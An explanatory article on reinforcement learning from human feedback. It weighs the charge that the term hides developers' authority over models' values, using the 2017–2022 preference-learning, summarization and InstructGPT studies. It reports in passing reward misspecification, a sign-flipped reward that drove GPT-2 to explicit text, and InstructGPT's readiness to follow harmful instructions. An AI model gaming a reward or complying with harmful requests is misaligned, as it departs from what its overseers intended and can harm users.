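# The charge that "human feedback" hides developers' authority over AI models' values

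## How training on human feedback works, and what the charge claims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. The developer, the company or research team that builds the model, pays raters to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. It then trains a second model to score answers by predicting which ones raters would pick, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. This last step is reinforcement learning, the general term for training by trial, error and numerical reward.

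Critics object that the words "human feedback" suggest a chatbot's values came from the raters, or from people in general. They argue that the values are mostly the developer's, because the developer chooses the raters, sets their instructions and decides what happens when they disagree.

### The pipeline

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of writing. At this stage, it will continue a cruel passage as readily as a kind one. Developers usually then train it on written examples of good answers so that it responds to requests. RLHF comes after this step.

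1. The developer assembles prompts: the questions and requests on which the model will practise.
2. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt. It picks its words partly by chance, so the answers differ.
3. Raters compare the answers and mark the better one, following written guidelines.
4. The developer trains a reward model on those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score.
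5. The chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that raters compare answers because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The winning answer may not be correct or admirable, since raters only have to prefer it to the alternative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later ones, using 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

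The reward model rests on one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The only inputs to the score are the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't show who the raters were or why they chose as they did.

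In the last step, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. Without the penalty, the chatbot would drift towards text that reads badly despite scoring well. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model.

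The choice of β can greatly change how often the finished chatbot gives the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its score, which is e^(r/β) with β as defined here. Suppose A leads B by one point, which corresponds to a 73–27 split among raters. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so if the starting model found the two answers equally likely, the finished chatbot almost always gives the majority's answer.

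Current practice is more complicated than these five steps. Leading chatbots go through many rounds of training, some of which reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Developers also use AI feedback, where a language model replaces the human rater and applies written principles. Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

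### What the reward model learns when raters disagree

The formula gives each answer only one score, which is a sensible way to average out the noise if raters differ because some were careless. But if they differ because they want different things from a chatbot, fitting that score amounts to holding a vote, and someone has to choose the rule for counting the votes.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers, taken across all raters. Suppose a user asks about a legal but risky diet. Answer A gives frank instructions, answer B gives instructions with warnings, and answer C declines to help. Sixty percent of raters value frankness and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 percent put safety first and rank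 them B, C, A.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A, frank | 60% | 2 |
| B, with warnings | 70% | 1 |
| C, declines | 20% | 0 |

When the reward model is trained on all the raters' choices, it ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Suppose the developer instead replaces each set of choices with the majority's verdict before training, as many prominent projects do according to Halpern and colleagues. The options are then ranked by how many contests they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases. The chatbot's attitude to risky diets changed because of a step in preparing the data that an engineer might well regard as tidying up.

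A minority can also lose something that matters a great deal to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains. Income shapes the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

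The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give every answer any score. Under those conditions, the scores of a contested pair differ only slightly, by 0.4 points for a 60–40 split. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that real reward models separate contested pairs by about as much as pairs on which raters agree, even when the training data include every rater's label. In practice, then, a large dissenting minority may have little effect on the scores.

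### Where someone decides what is good

Raters make thousands of small judgments in this process. Around them sit some larger ones.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes several ways a developer may choose raters. It may look for particular qualifications or a representative sample of the public, and it may drop raters whose answers are too often unexpected. If raters must agree with labels that the developer's own staff wrote to stay in the pool, those who remain will be the ones who judge as the staff do.

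Someone also writes the guidelines, which vary widely. Lambert describes detailed documents that the developer and the firm supplying the raters agree on, and that spell out corner cases and priorities. Coyne thinks the principles in RLHF are typically so thin ("avoid harmfulness") that they hardly encode the designers' preferences. Both descriptions fit real projects, so it makes sense to look at each project separately.

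The handling of disagreement is a third such point, as the diet example shows, and the choice of prompts is a fourth. The prompts determine which topics raters can influence directly. If no prompt mentions abortion, the raters' views on abortion can affect the chatbot only through how the reward model generalises from other subjects.

All of these depend on a policy that sets what the chatbot is for, what it must refuse, and which goal gives way when helpfulness and safety conflict. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that it often leaves unclear who has authority over the objectives and rarely states how to rank them when they conflict.

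One can test the charge by identifying the normative choices in training and finding out who made them. For this purpose, it is more useful to define normative choices narrowly, as decisions about how the model ought to behave. A chapter in Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* takes the broader view that every technical setting is a value choice. This is partly right, since even β affects how much a minority's view counts. But if every setting is a value choice, and engineers choose the settings, then the developer's authority follows by definition and no evidence could count against it.

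### The charge as an argument

Set out in steps, the charge runs like this:

1. RLHF pushes a model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and the scores come from raters' comparisons.
2. What raters prefer, and what becomes of their preferences in training, depends largely on who they are, what the guidelines tell them, which prompts they see and how the training merges their disagreements.
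3. The developer settles these matters, in line with its own policy.
4. So the developer, and not the raters, makes the main normative choices.
5. People who meet the term "human feedback" take it to mean that raters, or humans at large, supplied the model's values.
6. So the term hides the developer's part.

Critics tend to assert step 4, the claim about location, together with step 6, the claim about concealment, but the two claims need different evidence.

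The claim about location depends on steps 2 and 3. Whether "largely" is accurate in step 2 depends on how closely the developer directs the raters. A developer that gives them one vague word as guidance and never checks their work has left most of the decisions to them. Coyne raises a difficulty with the move from step 3 to step 4. Governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and a developer could in principle design the procedure, recruit the raters, and accept whatever they decide. So the fact that a developer built the procedure isn't enough to show that it made the choices. It also matters whether the developer kept the power to overrule raters and used it.

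It is also possible that nobody deliberately made some of the choices. Engineers who fit a Bradley–Terry model in effect adopt Borda's voting rule, but few set out to do so. Halpern and colleagues object that the usual statistical description presents this as a technical detail and so obscures a normative choice. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) also questions whether raters' responses reflect genuine preferences. If they often don't, it would be wrong to credit the raters with the result, but it wouldn't follow that the developer intended it. The developer is still answerable for a default it adopted, but that is a weaker finding than the charge suggests, because "authority" implies that someone decided.

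Step 5 is a claim about readers, and nothing in steps 1 to 4 supports it. The name can be read innocently. Researchers adopted it as an alternative to an older term, "preference-based reinforcement learning", to contrast the method with one in which a programmer writes the reward by hand. On that reading, "human" describes what the training signal is made from, not who is in charge. The literature sometimes moves from the first meaning to the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective as "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop". That description fits one person teaching one robot. In a company, "the human" becomes a rater, a vendor, a researcher and whoever approved the policy, and a reader can no longer tell from the description which of them defined the objective.

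So the claim about location can be true while the claim about concealment is false. With school exams, for example, an exam board writes the marking scheme and teachers mark the scripts. "Teachers marked the exams" is true and misleads hardly anyone about who set the standard, because the board publishes the scheme under its own name. A developer could likewise publish its guidelines, say that it wrote them, and explain that it hires raters to apply them. The developer would then hold all the normative authority, and the term "human feedback" would not hide this from anyone who had read the announcement.

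Developers' secrecy complicates the charge. Chalkidis found little information on how developers select and train raters. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), after a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is insufficient for outsiders to evaluate whose values a deployed system reflects. These are serious complaints, but a developer that withholds its guidelines hides its choices whatever it calls the method, and renaming RLHF would not make it publish them. The claim that the name conceals developers' authority is most plausible where the documents are missing, because outsiders then have little else to go on.

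### Four questions for each case

The charge is general and the training projects differ, so the way to test it is to put the same questions to each project.

Someone always hires the raters, so the standard they had to meet is more revealing than who chose them. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters might have. Under "extension", they apply the developer's judgment to more cases than its staff have time for, so it makes sense to select people who agree with the staff. Under "evidence", they know something the developer doesn't, about the facts or about what their community finds offensive. Under "authority", they decide in their own right as representatives of the public, so screening them for agreement with the developer would defeat the purpose.

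Whose standard the ratings reflect depends partly on who wrote the instructions and how much they left open. Raters apply someone else's standard when asked which answer best fits company policy, but they are invited to use their own when asked whether the system should be able to produce a given answer.

How was disagreement settled? Raters may disagree with each other, in which case the developer may average their ratings or take the majority view, or they may disagree with the researchers. Measuring raters against the researchers' own labels treats the researchers' judgment as correct. Measuring only how often raters match each other reveals less about whose judgment counts, since they may agree because the answer is plain or because they all studied the same guidelines.

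The question of who set the policy includes who chose the prompts, who ranked the conflicting goals, and who decided what the raters would have no say in.

The answers show where the choices were made. Testing for concealment also requires asking, for each answer, whether the developer disclosed it and whether someone who knew only the method's name would have guessed otherwise. Coyne calls the worst combination misattribution, in which a developer presents its raters as independent experts or representatives but keeps the decisions for itself. Responsibility for harm then appears to pass to the raters, although the developer still holds most of it.

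## The experiments that named the method, 2017 to 2020

"Human preferences" and "human feedback" became names for this method through work on simulated robots and Atari games, years before ChatGPT. Over the course of three papers, researchers went from applying the method to those tasks to using it for writing summaries. OpenAI staff wrote all three, the first with DeepMind researchers. The papers include the instructions that raters received, so readers can see who decided what.

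### What the human judgments replaced

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a programmer usually writes the formula for it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that it isn't clear how to write a formula for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A programmer can write an approximation, but the robot may then score highly without doing what anyone wanted. They instead showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and asked which was better. The system fitted a reward function to the answers while it practised, and the researchers kept collecting comparisons as its behaviour changed.

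OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates the advantage with a backflip. A simulated one-legged robot learned the trick from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. Their formula multiplies backward rotation by a sum of terms for height, velocity and sliding, with weights such as 0.3 and 0.05. The robot trained on it also flipped, but less elegantly. The word "human" originally marked this difference between training on a person's comparisons and training on a hand-written formula.

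DeepMind announced the work on 12 June 2017 under the heading "human feedback", and OpenAI announced it a day later under "human preferences". Kaufmann and colleagues trace the full phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to publications from 2021 and 2022, although researchers had been training systems on people's rewards and advice since the early 2000s.

The researchers supplied the standard for judging which clip was better. They hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and a list explained what those things were. For the hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. In the shooting game BeamRider, hitting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. Contractors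 also had to play each game for five minutes before rating it.

The instructions for the racing game Enduro show how much those sentences mattered. In the normal version, contractors were to favour clips in which the car overtakes others, and in "even mode", clips in which it stays level with the traffic. The game is the same, but the system learns to drive differently. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for the paper's even-mode result, as they did for the backflip and for a robot that moved forward on one leg.

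The researchers also chose the tasks. Apart from these new behaviours, the tasks were existing ones with known reward functions, which the researchers hid from the system during training and used to score it afterwards. The reward functions also let them check the contractors' answers independently. A contractor who preferred the clip with the lower reward had made a mistake, and the researchers allowed for such mistakes in their statistical model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

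Contractors did add something of their own. In Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, even before the car had passed anyone, and the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's true reward. For a simulated robot called Ant, their feedback also worked better than artificial answers computed from the true reward. That result is harder to credit to the contractors, because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright and attributed the improvement to that instruction.

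Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, wrote that the method removes the need for a human to specify a goal in advance. Taken literally, this doesn't fit the experiments, because the researchers had specified each goal in the instructions, in English instead of code. Later in the post, they describe the purpose more accurately as letting humans specify a goal that the environment doesn't contain. But someone who read only the earlier sentence could easily suppose that the contractors chose the goals. The ambiguity that critics complain about was therefore there from the start, although it mattered little for a goal like a backflip.

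### Summaries that raters liked and researchers didn't

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the main risk came when developers moved the method from controlling machines to producing language. Success can be clear in a control task, but developers kept much the same optimisation techniques for language, where values are vaguer.

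OpenAI's first attempt at that move had trouble with what counts as a good summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful way and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs. They received short written instructions and examples labelled by the researchers, since the instructions alone did not fully define the task.

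Those instructions told raters on the cheerful-writing task to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was positive. Then a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever raters rejected. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Raters could mark outputs down but had no say over the training. The researchers later wrote that the accident could have been prevented if any rater had been able to stop the run, as workers can with the cord on a Toyota assembly line.

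By majority vote of three raters, the model's summary beat the human-written reference 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. An even cruder method, using the first three sentences of the text as the summary, beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

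The researchers then labelled a sample of comparisons themselves to see how often people chose the same output:

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The paper's main text gives the figures for two raters as those for a researcher and a rater, apparently by mistake.)

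On the cheerful continuations, a rater was slightly more likely to agree with a researcher than with another rater, as one would expect if everyone had the same aim and the raters were less careful. On the Reddit summaries, a rater was more likely to agree with another rater than with a researcher. The raters may therefore have shared a standard of their own, but the evidence is weak because the figures for researchers and raters are uncertain by five points either way.

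The researchers considered two explanations for the copying. One was that the raters followed their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, they judged 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries.

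But that doesn't explain why the raters preferred copied text to the human-written references. The researchers concluded that what the raters evaluated didn't match the quality they wanted the model to learn. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers openly disagreed with the raters. They found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message, and they blamed haste, since a rater can work very quickly by choosing whichever summary copies. They gave no figures for how many raters worked this way.

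In the Atari experiments, the game's reward could reveal a contractor's mistakes. Summaries had no comparable check, so the researchers used their own judgment as the standard.

### Training raters to agree

The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), set out to close the gap. It defined the task as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers explained that they hired raters because they had limited capacity to do the comparisons themselves. Coyne calls the raters' role here "extension".

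The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group, so the earliest raters may have had some influence on the standard. In all, about 80 contractors took part, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post accompanying the paper.

New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on, they had to work fast enough and agree with the researchers often enough. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and fired the lowest performers. They paid raters by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed an obvious reason to rush.

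The written guidelines list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another, and told raters in the guidelines that they would learn this through practice and feedback. Someone who read only the guidelines would miss the part of the standard that the researchers conveyed case by case.

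On a test set of summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is about equal given the margins of error. Choosing randomly between two summaries would give 50%. When researchers had discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable to those from 2019, when raters chose among four outputs and guessing gave 25%. A rough correction is to subtract chance from each score, then divide by the difference between 100% and chance. The 38% from 2019 becomes (38 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 17%, and the 77% from 2020 becomes (77 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 54%.

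| Agreement above chance on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a rater | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| Two raters | 28% | 44% |

Researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, but raters agreed with researchers much more often. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figure for two raters covers the whole training set. On that larger set, raters and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time, or 46% after the correction, which is still a large rise. Because the team changed the hiring, instructions and feedback together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the rise came from more careful reading and how much from raters adopting the researchers' preferences.

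Stiennon and colleagues assessed "labeler accuracy" by how often a rater chose the summary they preferred, so they counted disagreement with themselves as error. But researchers who talked a comparison over ended up on the same side 95% of the time, which suggests that many of their initial differences were oversights. A rater who disagreed with a researcher might therefore have been the one who had read the post properly. Raters could raise such cases in the chat room or on a call, but the researchers' choice was still the benchmark, and a rater who kept disagreeing could lose the job.

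The researchers' standard also affected which reward model they used. They compared candidate models only on labels that raters had given with high confidence, and they set each rater's confidence threshold at the level where they expected 80% agreement with their own choices.

The raters' tastes still came through in places. They tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models learned to write up to the maximum length the researchers had set. After the researchers corrected for length, raters preferred the larger model's summary to the human-written one in 65% of comparisons, down from 70%.

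In another case, the researchers looked into a preference that surprised them and agreed with the raters. The raters scored the first three sentences of news articles above the human-written reference summaries, and raters had also preferred those opening sentences in 2019. The researchers examined a sample of these judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

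The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable. This casts doubt on part of the 2019 diagnosis, which assumed that the references were accurate and that the raters were cutting corners. The raters' disagreement was evidence that the researchers had been wrong about their own data, but the researchers still decided whether to accept that evidence.

### Whether defining a good summary decides anything about values

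One reply is that these practices are ordinary experimental design. Scientists who hire people to label photographs or code interviews also write instructions, train the labellers and check that they agree, and few would accuse them of imposing their values. A summary that invents facts is bad whoever judges it. Stiennon and colleagues took a similar view. They called deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward", and contrasted it with tasks on which people might disagree about how a model ought to behave.

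The reply is mostly right about the summaries themselves. They involve choices about what matters, but only small ones. In one of the Reddit posts, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will break down while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary conveys more of her situation but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of what troubles her. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one, and it would be a stretch to call either choice a moral position.

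The researchers also excluded some harder questions when they selected posts, using only forums on an approved list and filtering out topics such as graphic sex and suicide. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The researchers made a more clearly normative choice in 2019, with their rule about offensive text.

The reply has less force against the method that came out of these experiments. The researchers define the standard, teach it to the raters, and check whether they have learned it by measuring how often they agree with the researchers. This would work equally well for teaching raters a company's opinion on assisted dying. High agreement about summaries is a sign that the raters read carefully, but high agreement on a contested moral question might only show that they had learned which answer the company wanted.

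The 2020 publications give little support to the charge of concealment. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they hoped to align systems with "the designer's preferences", and they published excerpts from their instructions. OpenAI told general readers that the technique was "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". Jan Leike and others had similarly written in 2018 that the approach is agnostic about the ethical paradigm and the user's preferences. Lambert and colleagues quote that passage and add that an organisation that builds a product this way must therefore specify the ethics it used and explain whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

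Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that researchers' labels would probably not be an appropriate gold standard for tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they said, people from affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as raters. That would give raters some of the authority that the summarization project had kept for its researchers. But when OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 to handle a much wider range of requests, it again screened raters for agreement with its researchers.

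## InstructGPT, 2022

In January 2022, OpenAI changed the default language models on its API, the service through which businesses and programmers use its models. OpenAI had trained the old models, from the GPT-3 family, only to continue text. It had also trained the new ones, called InstructGPT, on human feedback. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story.

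In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT by extending the method of the summarization studies to whatever customers might ask for, including opinions, advice and sometimes help with something harmful. Raters influenced the result in two ways. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked the model's own answers to provide data for the reward model.

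### Choosing forty raters

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They tested candidates in four ways:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, marking as sensitive anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
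3. **Answering sensitive prompts.** Candidates wrote answers to prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Knowing different groups.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

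A 75% cutoff is stricter than it may sound. In the summarization project, two researchers picked the same summary only 73% of the time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a candidate who reached 75% on the rankings agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers might have expected to agree with each other.

The first three tests measured candidates against the researchers' judgment, which is one reason Coyne classes the raters' role here as "extension". The first test is the most clearly normative. The researchers gave judgmental and political text as examples of sensitive material, so candidates did better if their sense of what is too political resembled the researchers'. The fourth test looked for knowledge the researchers might not have themselves. They wanted a team that could recognise offence to many kinds of people, and they said they couldn't legally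 hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates what they knew.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report how the model would have turned out with the rejected candidates. Other data suggest that the choice of raters can matter a good deal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their filter tested consistency, not agreement with researchers, so the figure doesn't carry over to InstructGPT. But it shows that a developer can change the verdicts on harm just by deciding whose ratings to keep.

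Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and almost 90% had a university degree.

The researchers kept the team small so they could talk with it often. They answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and revised the instructions as they "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

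### One rater per comparison

When several raters judged the same pair of answers, any two of them agreed 72.6% of the time. But usually only one rater judged each pair, because a second rating would have cost more.

Each rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so one person's ranking could supply as many as 36 comparisons. If two raters agree on about 73% of pairs, that person would have been in the minority on between 16% and 27% of them. The lower figure holds if every pair is equally contested, and the higher one if the raters split evenly on just over half of the pairs and all agree on the rest.

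Most prompts therefore had no record of disagreement between raters. The reward model could average over raters only indirectly, by learning from different people's judgments of similar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues recognised the problem and wrote that labelling examples several times could help find where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They added that the average preference might be the wrong target anyway, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority whose views ought to count for more.

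This arrangement gave individual raters some power. Ouyang and colleagues describe no step in which researchers reviewed and corrected the rankings, so when only one rater saw a prompt, that rater's ranking was final. But raters were supposed to follow the researchers' instructions when ranking.

### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness first

The instructions told raters that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. These goals can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, explaining that this was "what we really care about".

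The researchers had a practical reason for training the model on a different order of priorities from the one they cared about. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they hadn't decided which ones. The right choice might vary by application, and a model that learned to refuse might start refusing harmless requests as well. They left the question of refusals for later work.

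Under the final instructions, raters were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer the other answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

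The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates what such a change can do. A landlord asks for a letter that will get a tenant to move out quickly. Answer A is a forceful letter full of veiled threats. Answer B is a milder letter that mentions the tenant's right to notice. Suppose that raters all see the two answers in the same way and give them these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total when helpfulness comes first (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Total when harmlessness comes first (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
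|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

A rater who follows the first set of weights picks A, and one who follows the second picks B. Now suppose that 80% of raters follow whichever instruction they receive and the other 20% pick the opposite answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A:

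- With helpfulness first, r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39.
- With harmlessness first, r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

The reward model now ranks the two letters in the opposite order, although no rater has changed their mind about how helpful or harmful either letter is. A scores higher when the helpfulness weight is above about 0.64, and B scores higher when it is below. OpenAI also set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, at only 0.02. With β that low, a gap of 1.39 would, in the ideal solution, make the chatbot write the threatening letter almost every time under one instruction and almost never under the other. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but it moves the chatbot in the same direction.

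The raters' perceptions also affect the result in this example. If they saw little harm in veiled threats and scored A at 0.8 for harmlessness, A would win under both instructions. The raters judge how harmful the letter is, and the researchers decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for help. Critics of the term "human feedback" are mainly concerned with the researchers' decision.

Did the order of priorities affect the real model? Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a second model with the order reversed, so there is no direct test. But InstructGPT behaved much as one would expect of a model trained to put the user's wishes first. The researchers gave their models the openings of sentences to complete, and an automatic detector scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for the largest models were:

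| What the prompt asked for | GPT-3 | Trained on raters' written answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite and respectful completion | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| A completion, with no further instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| The most biased and offensive language possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful and much more toxic when prompted to be offensive. That increase appeared after the training stage that used raters' rankings, and was absent from the model that had only imitated their written answers. Ouyang and colleagues called the tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They had knowingly allowed it when they chose the order of priorities, although any training that improves instruction-following might have had some of the same effect.

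For most prompts, the order of priorities probably made no difference. Helping someone brainstorm science fiction titles, for example, rarely requires a trade-off with harmlessness. Raters marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. The raters judged the finished model by a different order from the one it had learned, but they still preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time.

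### Why the model wouldn't commit itself about a pumpkin

Another instruction had an unwanted effect. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, because the result depends on the size, weight and density of the cannonball, among other things. It eventually added that the pumpkin might be completely obliterated.

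Ouyang and colleagues counted this as a mistake and suspected that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting what one doesn't know. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly even when there was little to be unsure about. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the instruction and training again.

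If they were right, the pumpkin answer is a good example of developers influencing a model's behaviour without deciding on it. The researchers did make a normative choice, since how confident an assistant ought to sound is partly a question of values, but they didn't choose to make its answer about pumpkins evasive. A developer's instruction can become exaggerated as raters interpret it and the reward model generalises from their ratings. The developer is still mainly responsible for the result, but it would be misleading to say that the model has the developer's values on this point.

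The researchers suspected that their choice of prompts had caused another fault. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise and the model had little practice in rejecting one. This could happen even if no rater approved of the false premise.

Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect raters' choices and, through them, the model. Later experiments confirm that the effect on raters' choices can be strong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people's stated preferences between sequences of actions shifted when researchers changed the interface and the training people received beforehand, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. These participants weren't judging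 a chatbot's answers, so the size of the effect may be different for raters who do.

### Raters who had no part in the training

To check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its 40 original raters, OpenAI hired a second group from the same two companies. These "held-out" raters had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters.

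The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. (An appendix to the preprint swaps the labels on these two figures.) One rater agreed with another about 73% of the time, so a reward model could predict a new rater's choices almost as well as another rater could.

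These results make it unlikely that the model mainly reflects the quirks of particular raters. The first also suggests that the screening test wasn't why people liked InstructGPT, since unscreened raters liked it too. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did.

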